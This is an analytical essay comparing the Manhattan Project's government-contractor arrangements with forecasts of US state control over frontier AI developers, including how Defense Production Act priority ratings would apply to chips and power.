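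DuPont did not want the larger job. Groves told its executives on 31 October that no other company could do the work and that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer. DuPont sent some of its best engineers to Chicago for several days, and on 10 November its officials told Groves that, even on favourable assumptions, regular production in 1945 was possible but unlikely, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*. The process was far outside DuPont's experience, and the company was already short of technical staff. In an interview quoted by the Nuclear Museum, its president, Walter Carpenter, later called the possible losses "appalling—cataclysmic" because nobody could be sure the reaction would not get out of hand.

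DuPont also asked the government to compare plutonium with the two other processes that might yield a bomb before it committed to any programme. According to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, OSRD and the Army responded by borrowing three DuPont employees for Warren Lewis's five-member review committee. The memorandum may exaggerate the company's part, since it reads in places like a record of DuPont's warnings in case the plant failed. But if the account is right, DuPont helped bring about the most important technical review of the year before it had accepted the contract.

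DuPont still hesitated after the review, but the government "insisted". Groves issued a letter of intent on 1 December, and the company signed a letter contract on 21 December. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History credits a telephone call from Roosevelt with persuading Carpenter. The call seems doubtful, because Carpenter remembered Groves telling him that the President wanted to go ahead, and the Department of Energy doesn't mention a call. The government pressed DuPont hard, but it used persuasion rather than a legal order.

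DuPont's terms were unusual even for the war. After the First World War, critics had called the company a "merchant of death" for its profits on explosives, and its leaders wanted to avoid that accusation again. They refused any profit and limited the fixed fee to one dollar, which Groves says the contract needed for purely legal reasons. The government received all patent rights. In return, it paid the company's costs and protected it against any losses or liabilities.

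Groves recalled, in a passage reprinted as Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*, that the government paid DuPont its dollar soon after the victory over Japan. Auditors then asked for 33 cents back because the contract had not run its full time. Time's *How to Make a Buck*, written when DuPont agreed to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb, reports instead that the company had received its dollar only the month before.

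Like OSRD's research contracts, DuPont's contract paid costs and no profit. Neither required the contractor to succeed. Bush wrote to a senator in December 1945 that a research contractor gets paid "regardless of whether he succeeds in resolving his research problem" (quoted in Owens), and DuPont agreed only to "attempt" to design, construct and operate a plant. By September 1943 scientists had made about four-millionths of a pound of plutonium, and the plant was supposed to make about a pound a day. No company could have promised that it would work, so the Army contracted for the plant on terms that OSRD had used for research.

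DuPont insisted on what the Department of Energy calls "complete control". It put the work under its Explosives Department, which already ran many wartime plants, and created a separate division to keep the work secret. Its Engineering Department managed construction. Groves and Compton liked this arrangement because it spared them from coordinating a university laboratory with a manufacturer. Compton's scientists in Chicago were less pleased because their laboratory now had a subordinate role, and relations with DuPont were tense at first.

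But DuPont controlled only how to do the job. The government chose the site. It was buying about 195 square miles for the plant and 25 more for workshops and a village, and leasing about 400 around them to keep other people out. DuPont recommended the equipment, the University of Chicago agreed to it, and the government accepted it. The Military Policy Committee and Roosevelt decided to build plutonium plants alongside two other kinds of plant.

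DuPont also kept its right to leave. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement at Hanford and promised to stay only until 31 October 1946. Groves thought this "most unfortunate from the government's standpoint", and Robert Patterson, by then Secretary of War, pleaded with Carpenter to reconsider. Carpenter declined, and General Electric took over. Carpenter explained in an interview that DuPont had wanted to "get out of it entirely" (*Walter S. Carpenter's Interview*, Voices of the Manhattan Project).

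### The plan to put scientists in uniform

At Los Alamos the Army first planned to go much further than it did with DuPont. Groves wanted a military laboratory whose scientists would be commissioned officers, and Oppenheimer originally agreed. On 30 January 1943 Oppenheimer met several physicists at the Biltmore Hotel in New York, including Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, who were working on radar at MIT under OSRD. Bacher asked Oppenheimer who would have final authority over the laboratory. According to Robert Seidel's *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, Bacher recalled that "it took some time to get it out of him" and that the answer horrified them.

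The physicists thought that military control would cause friction and damage morale. Oppenheimer told Conant that their main objection was the loss of scientific autonomy, because a superior officer could give an instruction on any question and the whole laboratory would have to obey. Bacher and Hans Bethe, another physicist Oppenheimer wanted, had worked with Army officers at MIT and believed that a military regime would be too inflexible. Oppenheimer warned Conant that physicists would stick together on this, and that some who had planned to come might change their minds.

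Groves and Conant offered a compromise in a letter of 25 February. The laboratory would be strictly civilian while it was mainly doing research. When it moved on to large experiments with dangerous materials, which would not happen before 1 January 1944, its scientists and engineers would become officers. The Manhattan District's history of Los Alamos describes the first stage as "an organization of the OSRD type". Bacher accepted the job and simultaneously submitted his resignation, effective the day the laboratory became military. Rabi stayed at MIT but agreed to consult. Even with the compromise, Oppenheimer recruited only 15 of the 33 physicists he sought, by Seidel's count.

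The Army dropped the plan for a second stage because, according to the Manhattan District, the difficulties it had expected from a civilian laboratory did not appear. The Department of Energy's *Establishing Los Alamos* gives the need for tighter security in the final stages as the original reason for the plan. By 1944 Groves already had a fence, guards and censors, so commissioning the scientists would probably have added little security. It would also have led Bacher, and perhaps others, to leave at a critical time.

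The University of California employed the civilian staff instead. It began under a letter of intent from OSRD that took effect on 1 January 1943. In April the Army replaced the letter with a formal contract, backdated to 1 January. The university sent a business officer to the site and opened a purchasing office in Los Angeles. Suppliers delivered goods to that office, which shipped them on to Los Alamos so that nobody could work out from the orders what the laboratory was doing. The Army kept the university's name secret until September 1945.

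Los Alamos was still a more military place than this arrangement suggests. It was an Army post, and its commanding officer and Oppenheimer both reported to Groves. During construction, the Army's engineers would not let the scientists move a shelf or change the direction of a door until the builders had finished everything according to the original drawings. The Army also sent soldiers with technical skills, and in May 1945 they made up 1,055 of the laboratory's 2,231 staff. The civilians who went to the Pacific island of Tinian to assemble the bombs had to wear uniforms, and the Army gave them honorary ranks based on their salaries, though they stayed on the university's payroll.

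Groves therefore got control of nearly everything around the research, but the scientists did not become officers under his command. This was mostly because he needed a few dozen people who already had important war work, much of it under OSRD contracts, and who could refuse to come. Oppenheimer also won responsibility for security inside the laboratory, so no officer would decide which scientists could talk to each other there.

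### A civilian agency takes over

The civilian Atomic Energy Commission took control of atomic energy from the Army on 1 January 1947 and kept the operating contractors. General Electric stayed at Hanford, and the University of California continued to run Los Alamos. The contract the university had signed with the Manhattan District in 1943 still had the same number in 1961, when the laboratory published its wartime history.

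In 1950 the commission asked DuPont to build new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. DuPont again agreed to work for its costs and a nominal fee, which was one dollar a year according to the American Institute of Physics. It ran the plant until 1989. Carpenter thought the new plant had cost three or four times as much as the old ones. A civilian agency could therefore contract for a plant larger than Hanford without the Army managing the work.

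This is probably the best evidence against the idea that the bomb was too big for civilians to manage, though it does not show that OSRD could have done the same in 1942. The commission had statutory authority and had taken over a working system of plants and contractors from the Army. DuPont had also built reactors by 1950. OSRD would have had to start with a company that knew nothing about reactors and a process that nobody had yet made work.

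### What the contractors did not decide

Although the contracts continued, the people directing the project changed. Compton, Lawrence and Urey all lost their votes on research contracts, and the change was greatest for Compton. His laboratory had led the plutonium work, but by September 1943 its formal role in choosing equipment for Hanford was to agree to DuPont's recommendations.

A defender of the continuity view could answer that research contractors never had complete freedom either. Bush always had the final say over OSRD's money, and DuPont's request for a review shows that a contractor could still influence the programme under Groves. These are good reasons to think the change was one of degree. Still, DuPont's influence did not give it the right to decide. It could ask the government to compare the methods, or refuse to take part, but it could not choose a different method or site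 at the government's expense.

Hanford and Los Alamos were therefore both under direct management, although the companies and universities kept their employees and much of their say over methods. The bomb project showed that OSRD's loose kind of research contract had stopped working, not that contracting itself had reached a limit. Diffusion, plutonium and the bomb itself had to be ready at about the same time, which required someone who could overrule each laboratory.

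DuPont seems to have accepted this division readily. When the commission approached the company in 1950, its new president, Crawford Greenewalt, demanded full responsibility for designing and building the reactors and for operating them at least initially. He wanted a letter from President Truman on whether the country needed the reactors, and did not ask for a say in that question himself.

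## Three forecasts about government control of frontier AI

People who call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI mean different things. Some want the government to pay AI companies to go faster, and others expect it to take command, as it did at Hanford, where it chose the programme and DuPont agreed to carry it out. Most have in mind a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of intellectual task, or superintelligence, which would be far better than people. Other forecasters expect no such project. Some of them think the government will acquire control piece by piece, and others think it will keep buying AI from private companies, as it buys electricity.

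### A government-led project

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known forecast of a government project. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Fortune (2025) likens the essay to the "Long Telegram" in which the diplomat George Kennan warned Washington about the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund, so he has a financial interest in how seriously investors take his views on AI.

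He thinks that a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war, and that no government would leave such a weapon with a startup once it understood what the startup was building. He expects officials to understand this late and then act suddenly. He compares this to the Covid response in early 2020, when the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks, Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP.

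He expects the change to follow frightening demonstrations, such as an AI system that helps a novice make a biological weapon or hacks critical systems by itself. The discovery that Chinese spies have penetrated American AI companies could also trigger it. The leading companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

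Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow for the decisions involved. Suppose safety tests on a new model give ambiguous results just as intelligence agencies report that China has stolen it and is racing ahead. Someone has to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. A chief executive has no public mandate to make that choice, and competition pushes every company not to delay. The United States keeps its nuclear weapons under one chain of command instead of letting several companies have arsenals, and he sees no reason to treat superintelligence differently.

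In the project he describes, the government would directly manage the work without owning the private companies that do it. He doubts that researchers will become military employees. He expects something like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud providers, with the government "at the helm".

Some of his history is shaky. He writes that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project. Harry Truman didn't know while he was vice president, but Henry Wallace did, and a few congressional leaders knew by 1944. The Covid comparison supports a sudden, expensive response better than it supports a takeover, since the government bought its vaccines from private companies.

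Aschenbrenner's political predictions have so far done worse than his technical ones. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard that runs to 21 May 2026, reports that the companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to create the project. The scorecard calls this verdict provisional because some deadlines fall in 2027–28 or later. He expected Washington to become alarmed only around 2026 or 2027, so the lack of a project by May 2026 is weak evidence against him.

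The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, uses the same comparison for a different kind of program. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) begins by recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Congress would give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would give AI-related items a DX rating, today's counterpart of the AAA rating that Groves used. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies.

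Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that it "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies", and described the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as contracts with industry. Companies did most of the work in the 1940s, as he suggested, but the government set the programme, and neither of the commission's measures would give it that sort of power over AI. As written, the recommendation is for money and priority. Kuiken said the commission had left the method to the executive branch, though, and officials could write that power into a multiyear contract.

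The commission's trigger is competition with China, but its evidence for urgency is mixed. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) describes the two countries as neck-and-neck across emerging technologies. In AI, it puts the United States ahead in models and total computing power, and the United States and its allies ahead in advanced chips. Its key findings mention numerous Chinese efforts to build advanced models, some led by the government, but no crash programme for AGI. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called the evidence "threadbare". Kuiken answers that the United States should assume China may be further ahead than it looks, and should not rely on the intelligence agencies to find out in time. That is a reasonable argument for preparing, but it could justify a crash programme in almost any technology.

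A year later, the first recommendation in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) was for a single agency to deal with China's evasion of export controls and sanctions. The commission may still support an AGI programme, even though it listed a different recommendation first. The USCC has scheduled its next annual report for 18 November 2026, with the "AI tech stack" among its topics.

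*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) contains the most detailed plan. Harris and Harris spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators and researchers at the leading AI companies. They believe China has almost certainly penetrated all the frontier developers. American security agencies can't lawfully spy on those companies, so a breakthrough at one of them might reach the Chinese military before it reached the American one. Harris and Harris argue that the United States has no lead to protect until the companies are secure.

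Much of their evidence comes from anonymous sources, and they have redacted long passages. The public cases they cite include a former Google engineer who stole trade secrets and a Chinese group that sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees. These cases show that China is trying to penetrate AI developers and that companies have lost secrets, but not that China has penetrated every developer.

Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists Harris and Harris consulted, including some in government, thought the government would run such a project badly from day to day. They therefore propose that a department, probably the Department of Energy, supervise it from above and closely monitor security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command. Investors would keep paying for more capable models and earn returns on those the project could safely sell. The government would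 pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. Harris and Harris divide the funding this way partly because they doubt the government could afford the whole project. They think Congress might pay for it after a sufficiently alarming warning, but by then it would probably be too late to build a secure project.

| Proposal | Who directs | Who pays | Who does the work |
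|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | The government, over a merged effort | Congress, at least for much of the chips and power | AI companies and cloud providers, with core researchers at a secure site |
| USCC | Left to the executive branch | The government, through multiyear contracts | AI, cloud and data-centre companies |
| Harris and Harris | The government supervises and watches security, control and the chain of command; companies run the daily work | Investors for capabilities, the government for the rest | AI companies, in partnership with the government |

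### Control through many separate powers

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke expect the government to get most of what it wants without any such project, through a process they call soft nationalization. The government would acquire powers over AI developers one at a time as its national security concerns grew, and would take ownership only as a last resort. Each new capability that mattered to national security, such as automated cyberattacks, would prompt further measures, so no single event would trigger the whole change.

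They list thirteen groups of measures, each ranging from light to heavy. Oversight might start with monitoring and lead to permanent government liaisons inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Management might start with advisers and end with government-approved executives, as at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. Developers might at first have to report large training runs and later have to get permission for them. The government could start by asking who a developer's customers are and end up as the only distributor of its models.

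Their case against consolidation is mostly practical. When they wrote, frontier AI had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, which made it unlike nuclear research or any industry a government had nationalized. Some of the leading developers are part of much larger companies, such as Google and Meta, that have built their long-term plans around AI. Taking over only the AI division would damage the rest of the business and start a huge legal and political fight. American policymakers also tend to credit competition for the country's technical lead, so they would be reluctant to merge the competitors.

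This forecast is closer to Aschenbrenner's than it first appears. Cheng and Katzke read him as predicting that the government will nationalize frontier research, but he says it needn't take ownership. The two forecasts do differ on whether the developers will merge and how abruptly control will change. A government that approved training runs, appointed executives and chose customers would be managing developers directly, even if it had acquired each power separately. Nobody could then name the day of the handover, as Smyth could for the 1943 transfer of the research contracts.

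Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how the government might use separate powers to create a single project without changing who owns the companies. The government might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept contracts and to take so much of the available computing power that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. She notes that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

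Government control of AI has not grown steadily since Cheng and Katzke wrote. They cited the limits on chip exports to China, which began in 2022, as an early sign of growing control. President Biden's executive order on AI followed about a year later and made developers of large models share safety-test results with the government. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, it was the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI, and it was gone by the end of January 2025. Export controls had also loosened by May 2026, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Cheng and Katzke expect the government to respond to events, so a serious incident could still bring heavier measures. But their forecast puts little weight on the possibility that governments will give up powers over AI.

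### Governments as customers

The case for continued private development accepts much of what Aschenbrenner says about the technology. It grants that AI may soon automate most intellectual work and that armies will depend on it. But armies depend on electricity too. Tanks and missiles need it, as do the factories that make them, yet private companies developed it and still produce most of it. Steel, explosives and computing are also essential to war, and the government is mostly a customer for them, often not the largest. (The Pentagon did pay for the network that became the internet, but it didn't keep control of it.)

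On this view, a government can protect a military advantage by guarding the last few steps of production and can leave the earlier steps open and private. A rival with electricity and jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the right engineers. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the government oversees an unusually large part of their supply chain.

Whether AI is another exception depends on how much a user has to add to a model before it is militarily useful. Supporters of this view cite an example from Aschenbrenner's own essay. In 2024, GPT-4 could solve only about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, while Devin, which gave a model extra tools, solved 14–23%. If secret data and specialised tools provide most of the military value, the Pentagon can buy the model and guard the rest, which it already knows how to do.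 But models have improved greatly since then. A model that could build its own tools and find the information it needed would leave the Pentagon with much less to guard, and a model that was effectively a weapon as delivered would trigger state control.

The comparison with electricity is also weak because a model, unlike a power station, can be stolen by copying files. A thief who copies its weights, the numbers it learned in training, has most of the product. And calling the government a "customer" understates how much control governments have had over private industry in wartime. In 1942 the steel mills stayed private, but the War Production Board could tell a manufacturer whose order to fill first.

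### A project that rivals would attack

Other writers think a state project is possible but unwise. In 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that an American project would invite sabotage. China might fear that the United States would use superintelligence to dominate it, or that the United States would lose control of the system, and either fear would give China a reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Groves faced little such danger from Germany.

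Harris and Harris visited a large AI data centre with former special forces operators, who identified an attack costing $20,000–30,000 that could disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months. Simple additions to the building could block the cheapest versions of this attack.

They don't think this is a reason to avoid a state project. They argue that a private company close to superintelligence would provoke China too, and they expect China would then steal its model and sabotage its facilities. This is a good defense of a purely defensive project, but theirs would include operations to disrupt Chinese AI work from the start, and they accept that these could lead to escalation. A company selling AI models would not normally do that, so their plan would give China an extra reason to attack.

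Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralization is likely or desirable, but she warns that a careless project could harm national security more than leaving development in private hands. She wants Congress to create a board of technical experts with the legal power to block the training of new models. She also wants the project's leaders to remain free to abandon the race if they find they can't build AGI safely, though a project founded to beat China would have trouble quitting even if its rules allowed it.

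### Where the forecasts part

Even supporters of a state project disagree about whether private companies can get the money, chips and power they need. Aschenbrenner expects the cost to reach trillions of dollars and require Congress's involvement. Harris and Harris think private investors have done a great job of funding capabilities so far. Cheng and Katzke treat private funding as an obstacle to a government takeover. The size of the uranium project helps explain the Army's role in 1942. If private funding holds up, the same argument will be much weaker for AI, because developers would already have the money and engineers that OSRD lacked.

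Harris and Harris worry more about a shortage of secure equipment. One Taiwanese company makes about 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor servers and keep working when they are off. An attacker who controlled these chips could do serious damage. The government could encourage an American alternative by promising to buy it, without taking any control over AI research.

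On secrecy, much depends on whether companies are unable to protect their models or merely unwilling. Aschenbrenner thinks that a private company probably can't withstand a determined Chinese effort without extensive help from the intelligence agencies. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that reached a similar conclusion about government help. But a former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that, in his opinion, the company didn't care enough about security. He guessed that its leaders feared falling behind if they tightened security and expected only mild punishment if they didn't. If he is right, a strict rule for all American developers, which would be a fairly mild form of soft nationalization, would remove much of the problem, since none would fall behind another by obeying it.

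If the companies can't protect their models, they need the government's help, but they don't necessarily need the government to manage them. Even Harris and Harris would not hand all security over to the state. They consider government clearances far too slow and prefer private background checks, provided the project picks good firms to do them.

The forecasts disagree most about whether the state can rely on private developers. The comparison with electricity and steel assumes that the government can change suppliers, which would make relying on them fairly safe. Aschenbrenner expects only two or three leading developers to remain as costs rise, and he thinks the head of one might eventually be able to overthrow the government. Cheng and Katzke would presumably answer that board seats and inspectors could reduce that danger without a merger. The Pentagon had a more ordinary problem with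 relying on a private developer in 2026, when it and Anthropic disagreed over contract terms.

Any of these arrangements would require the government to know what the developers have built. Harris and Harris heard repeatedly that some companies carefully filter what they tell officials. One former researcher said that the government was not even allowed to talk to people at the companies. Harris and Harris want national security officials to have direct, trusted contact with technical staff, including whistleblowers, whether or not a state project goes ahead.

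## Whether AI developers would need government priority for chips and power

In 1942 the uranium project needed more money than OSRD had, and materials that other war programmes also wanted. Frontier AI developers mostly have the money, or have partners who do, but they are short of chips, memory and electricity. A government could help with those shortages without taking charge of their work.

### Spending in the 1940s and in 2026

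The Manhattan District spent $2.2 billion, or roughly $40 billion in today's money, as consumer prices have risen about eighteenfold since 1945. After first-quarter earnings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026 alone (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Some of them later raised their plans, including Amazon, whose plan reached about $220 billion in July (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, 2026).

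The gap is smaller as a share of national output, but still large. The American economy produced about $220 billion in 1944, and the District's total spending was about 1% of that. Deborah Stine's 2009 comparison of large federal research programmes for the Congressional Research Service put the District's share in its peak year at about 0.4%. The four companies' plans for 2026 equal a little over 2% of American output. Some of that money will go abroad or to uses such as Amazon's warehouses, but half of it would still be more than twice the District's peak share. A government project that took 0.4% of output today would cost about $130 billion a year, well under what Amazon alone plans to spend.

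OSRD was in a very different position, because it had no customers or investors to pay for plants that its budget could not cover.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not among these four companies, and they depend on investors and on larger partners for much of their computing. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that the government might guarantee the borrowing for its data centres. She soon withdrew this, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted such guarantees. A guarantee would have resembled the protection against losses that DuPont got in 1942, but DuPont also accepted the government's choice of programme and site, and a lender can require repayment without making those choices.

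Private funding had not run short by 2026, but a shortage of money could still trigger a shift toward government later. If the four companies' spending doubled twice more, it would reach $2.9 trillion a year, or about 9% of present output, and private investors might well stop before then. Aschenbrenner's forecast that Congress will have to appropriate trillions depends on something like this happening.

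### What money does not buy quickly

An AI data centre needs specialised processors, very fast memory, a site and a lot of electricity. Nvidia designs most of the processors, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the memory. A new factory for either takes years to build, so even a buyer with unlimited money can't increase the industry's output much this year and can only get a larger share of it.

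Memory became especially scarce because AI processors use a stacked kind that, by Micron's estimate, takes about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory. In October 2025 SK Hynix said customers had already claimed all its memory production for 2026. Two months later Micron told investors that it expected the shortage to last beyond 2026 and that it could meet only half to two-thirds of some key customers' demand. Memory makers have an interest in telling customers that supplies are tight, but Micron also announced that month that it would stop selling memory to consumers, which a company with spare capacity would be unlikely to do.

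AI companies have mostly been winning the competition for chips. In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix for as many as 900,000 wafers of memory a month, a large part of the world's output. Makers of phones and personal computers have had to pay more or wait. The bomb project asked for priority because landing craft and aircraft ranked ahead of it. In a memory shortage today, the Pentagon might be the one asking for priority, on behalf of a weapons maker that AI companies had outbid.

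Electricity is harder to buy than chips, because a data centre needs a grid connection, which may require new power lines and power stations. By late 2025 companies had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, to connect large new users, mostly data centres, with a combined demand of more than 200 gigawatts. Demand on the whole Texas grid had peaked at about 85 gigawatts in 2023. Many requests were speculative, since a developer can apply in several places and build in only one, but the queue was long enough that Texas paused data-centre connections in 2026.

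Companies can work around a slow grid. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it built its first data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, and it ran gas turbines on the site because the local grid could not supply enough power in time. But buyers also have to wait for turbines and for large transformers, which took more than two years to arrive in 2025.

Congress has been working on permits rather than priority for AI developers. On 30 September 2026 four senators from both parties unveiled a bill that would widen federal authority over interstate power lines and limit full environmental reviews to two years. It would also make data centres pay the transmission costs of their own demand, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). The bill would help a steelworks as much as an AI developer. It might do little for Texas, whose grid lies mostly outside federal regulation.

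Finding sites is the easiest of these problems. Companies have bought land and built on it without help from the Corps of Engineers, and the government also has land to offer. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its properties for AI data centres and power plants, including Oak Ridge, on the Tennessee land that Colonel Marshall hesitated to buy, and Savannah River, where DuPont built reactors for the Atomic Energy Commission.

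| Shortage | What a priority rating could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | Move a buyer ahead of others at an American seller | Bind a factory in Taiwan, or add capacity |
| Memory | The same, at Micron's American plants | Bind factories in South Korea |
| Turbines and transformers | Bring one project's equipment forward | Shorten the queue as a whole |
| Grid connections | Speed up some of the equipment for a new line | Grant a permit or settle a dispute over the route |
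| Sites | Very little | Replace a local zoning decision |

### How the Defense Production Act works

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the modern basis for the kind of priority that Groves got from Donald Nelson. It lets the President require a company to accept an order that promotes national defence and fill it ahead of others, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. The Commerce Department applies these powers to most industrial goods, including chips, through a regulation called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. The Energy Department has a similar system for energy.

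There are now only two ratings, DO and DX, whereas the wartime system had more, with AAA at the top. A DO order takes priority over any unrated order, and a DX order takes priority over both. The Pentagon puts DO on most of its ordinary contracts and reserves DX for a short list of programmes that its leaders have approved. To be valid, a rated order must include the rating, a specific delivery date (not "as soon as possible"), a signature and a statement that the regulation applies.

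The supplier must then accept the order unless the regulation allows it to refuse. It may refuse if the buyer won't meet its usual terms, if it doesn't supply the item, or if it makes the item only for itself and hasn't sold any in the past two years. The last exception might protect a company that designs chips solely for its own data centres. The supplier can't charge the government more than it charges a comparable customer. A person who deliberately disobeys risks a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

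Once a supplier has accepted a rated order, it must rearrange its production if it can't otherwise meet the delivery date. This can mean giving one customer's nearly finished goods to another. The supplier must also put the same rating on its orders for the parts it needs, and its suppliers must do the same with theirs.

Allocation goes further, because officials decide how much of a scarce supply goes to each use. The regulation allows three kinds of order. A set-aside requires a supplier to reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived. A directive tells a company to take or stop an action, such as switching a production line to another product. An allotment sets the maximum quantity that may go to a specific use. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and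 that the government can't otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting the market.

An AI developer can only get a priority rating for its purchases if the government places a rated order with it or approves its project as a national defence programme. The developer can then use the rating to buy whatever it needs for that work, but not for its commercial products. The work would therefore have to serve a government purpose, but the government wouldn't have to manage it.

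AI would probably meet the requirement that an order promote national defence. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have used the Act to subsidise favoured industries by continually widening the definition of national defence. In October 2026 the Trump administration said it would use money available under the Act to increase refining and lower fuel prices, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). A military AI programme surely has a stronger claim to be national defence than lower fuel prices do.

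The Act also has limits that matter for direct management. It excludes contracts of employment, so the government could not use it to make a researcher work on a government project, just as Groves could not make a physicist come to Los Alamos. The original Act let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, notes. The powers to fix prices and wages and to settle labour disputes expired the same year.

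The priority and allocation powers were in force in the autumn of 2026, but only through short extensions. They had lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended the Act to 30 January 2026 and, in its annual defence bill, to 30 September (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A stopgap spending bill moved that date to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026), and President Trump signed it on 2 September (Mondaq, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). In early December the White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap to last until 31 March (Akin, *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps*, 2026). Congress would have to extend the Act again, in that law or another, to avoid a second lapse in little more than a year.

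Parts of the Act would still apply during a lapse. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies can't issue new rated contracts during a lapse or add ratings to existing ones, but they can arguably keep placing rated orders under contracts that already have a rating. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists a few parts of the Act that never expire, including one that protects companies from damages when they break a contract in order to obey the Act.

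### When the supplier has already sold everything

In a hypothetical example, an American company sells 100,000 AI chips a month. It has promised 90,000 of them to cloud companies under ordinary contracts, and 10,000 to a weapons programme under a DO-rated order. On 1 March the Energy Department sends it a DO-rated order for 120,000 chips to be delivered by 30 June.

1. The company has fifteen working days to answer (ten if the order were DX). It can't refuse on the ground that it has sold all its chips, because unrated orders are not a valid reason.
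2. It leaves the weapons programme's chips alone. That order has the same rating, and the company accepted it earlier.
3. It has 360,000 other chips to deliver between March and June, and it takes the department's 120,000 from those. The cloud companies get 60,000 a month between them instead of 90,000.
4. It decides which cloud company waits. The regulation does not, so the company can spread the shortage evenly or protect its best customer.
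5. It puts the DO rating on its orders for memory and other parts. American suppliers have to honour the rating. A supplier in Taiwan or South Korea does not, though the Pentagon has an arrangement with South Korea under which it can ask companies there to give priority voluntarily.

Suppose the department had wanted 500,000 chips by the same date. The company could not deliver them even if the cloud companies got nothing. It would have to refuse the June date and offer the earliest one it could meet, which at 90,000 chips a month would be the middle of August. With a DX rating, the highest in the system, the department could also take the weapons programme's chips and have its 500,000 by the end of July. That would save only a little over two weeks, because a rating does not increase the factory's output.

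Something similar happened during the Covid pandemic. In December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics announced that patients would have trouble getting Tepezza, its drug for a disease that damages the eyes. Horizon had booked time at a plant run by Catalent, a contract manufacturer, but Catalent had to give that time to Covid vaccines because the government had put priority ratings on those orders. The Tepezza shortage lasted several months, but the government got the vaccines made without having to run Catalent's plant.

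### The Genesis Mission

The government has also organised computing for AI without using ratings. In November 2025 President Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* announced a programme "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directed the Energy Department to combine its laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one research platform. The department had 60 days to propose at least twenty scientific problems and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of them.

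The department did this through partners, announcing agreements in December 2025 with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. It had already arranged for Nvidia and Oracle to build a machine with 100,000 processors at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, which grew out of Compton's wartime laboratory. For two machines at Oak Ridge, the chip company AMD and its partners were to supply the equipment and much of the capital, and the department was to provide the site. They would share the computing time.

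The department therefore directs the platform and chooses the problems, while the companies still direct their own models. It has less control than OSRD had over the uranium project in the spring of 1942. The comparison with the Manhattan Project applies to the programme's ambition but not its organisation.

The 1942 precedent also fits poorly on scale. The Argonne machine would have about half as many processors as xAI had in Memphis in 2025. In 1942 contractors needed the Army to get them copper and pumps, whereas in the Genesis Mission the government went to companies for processors because they had more than it did. A developer with that much equipment has little reason to give up control of its programme in return for help with supplies.

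### A war over Taiwan

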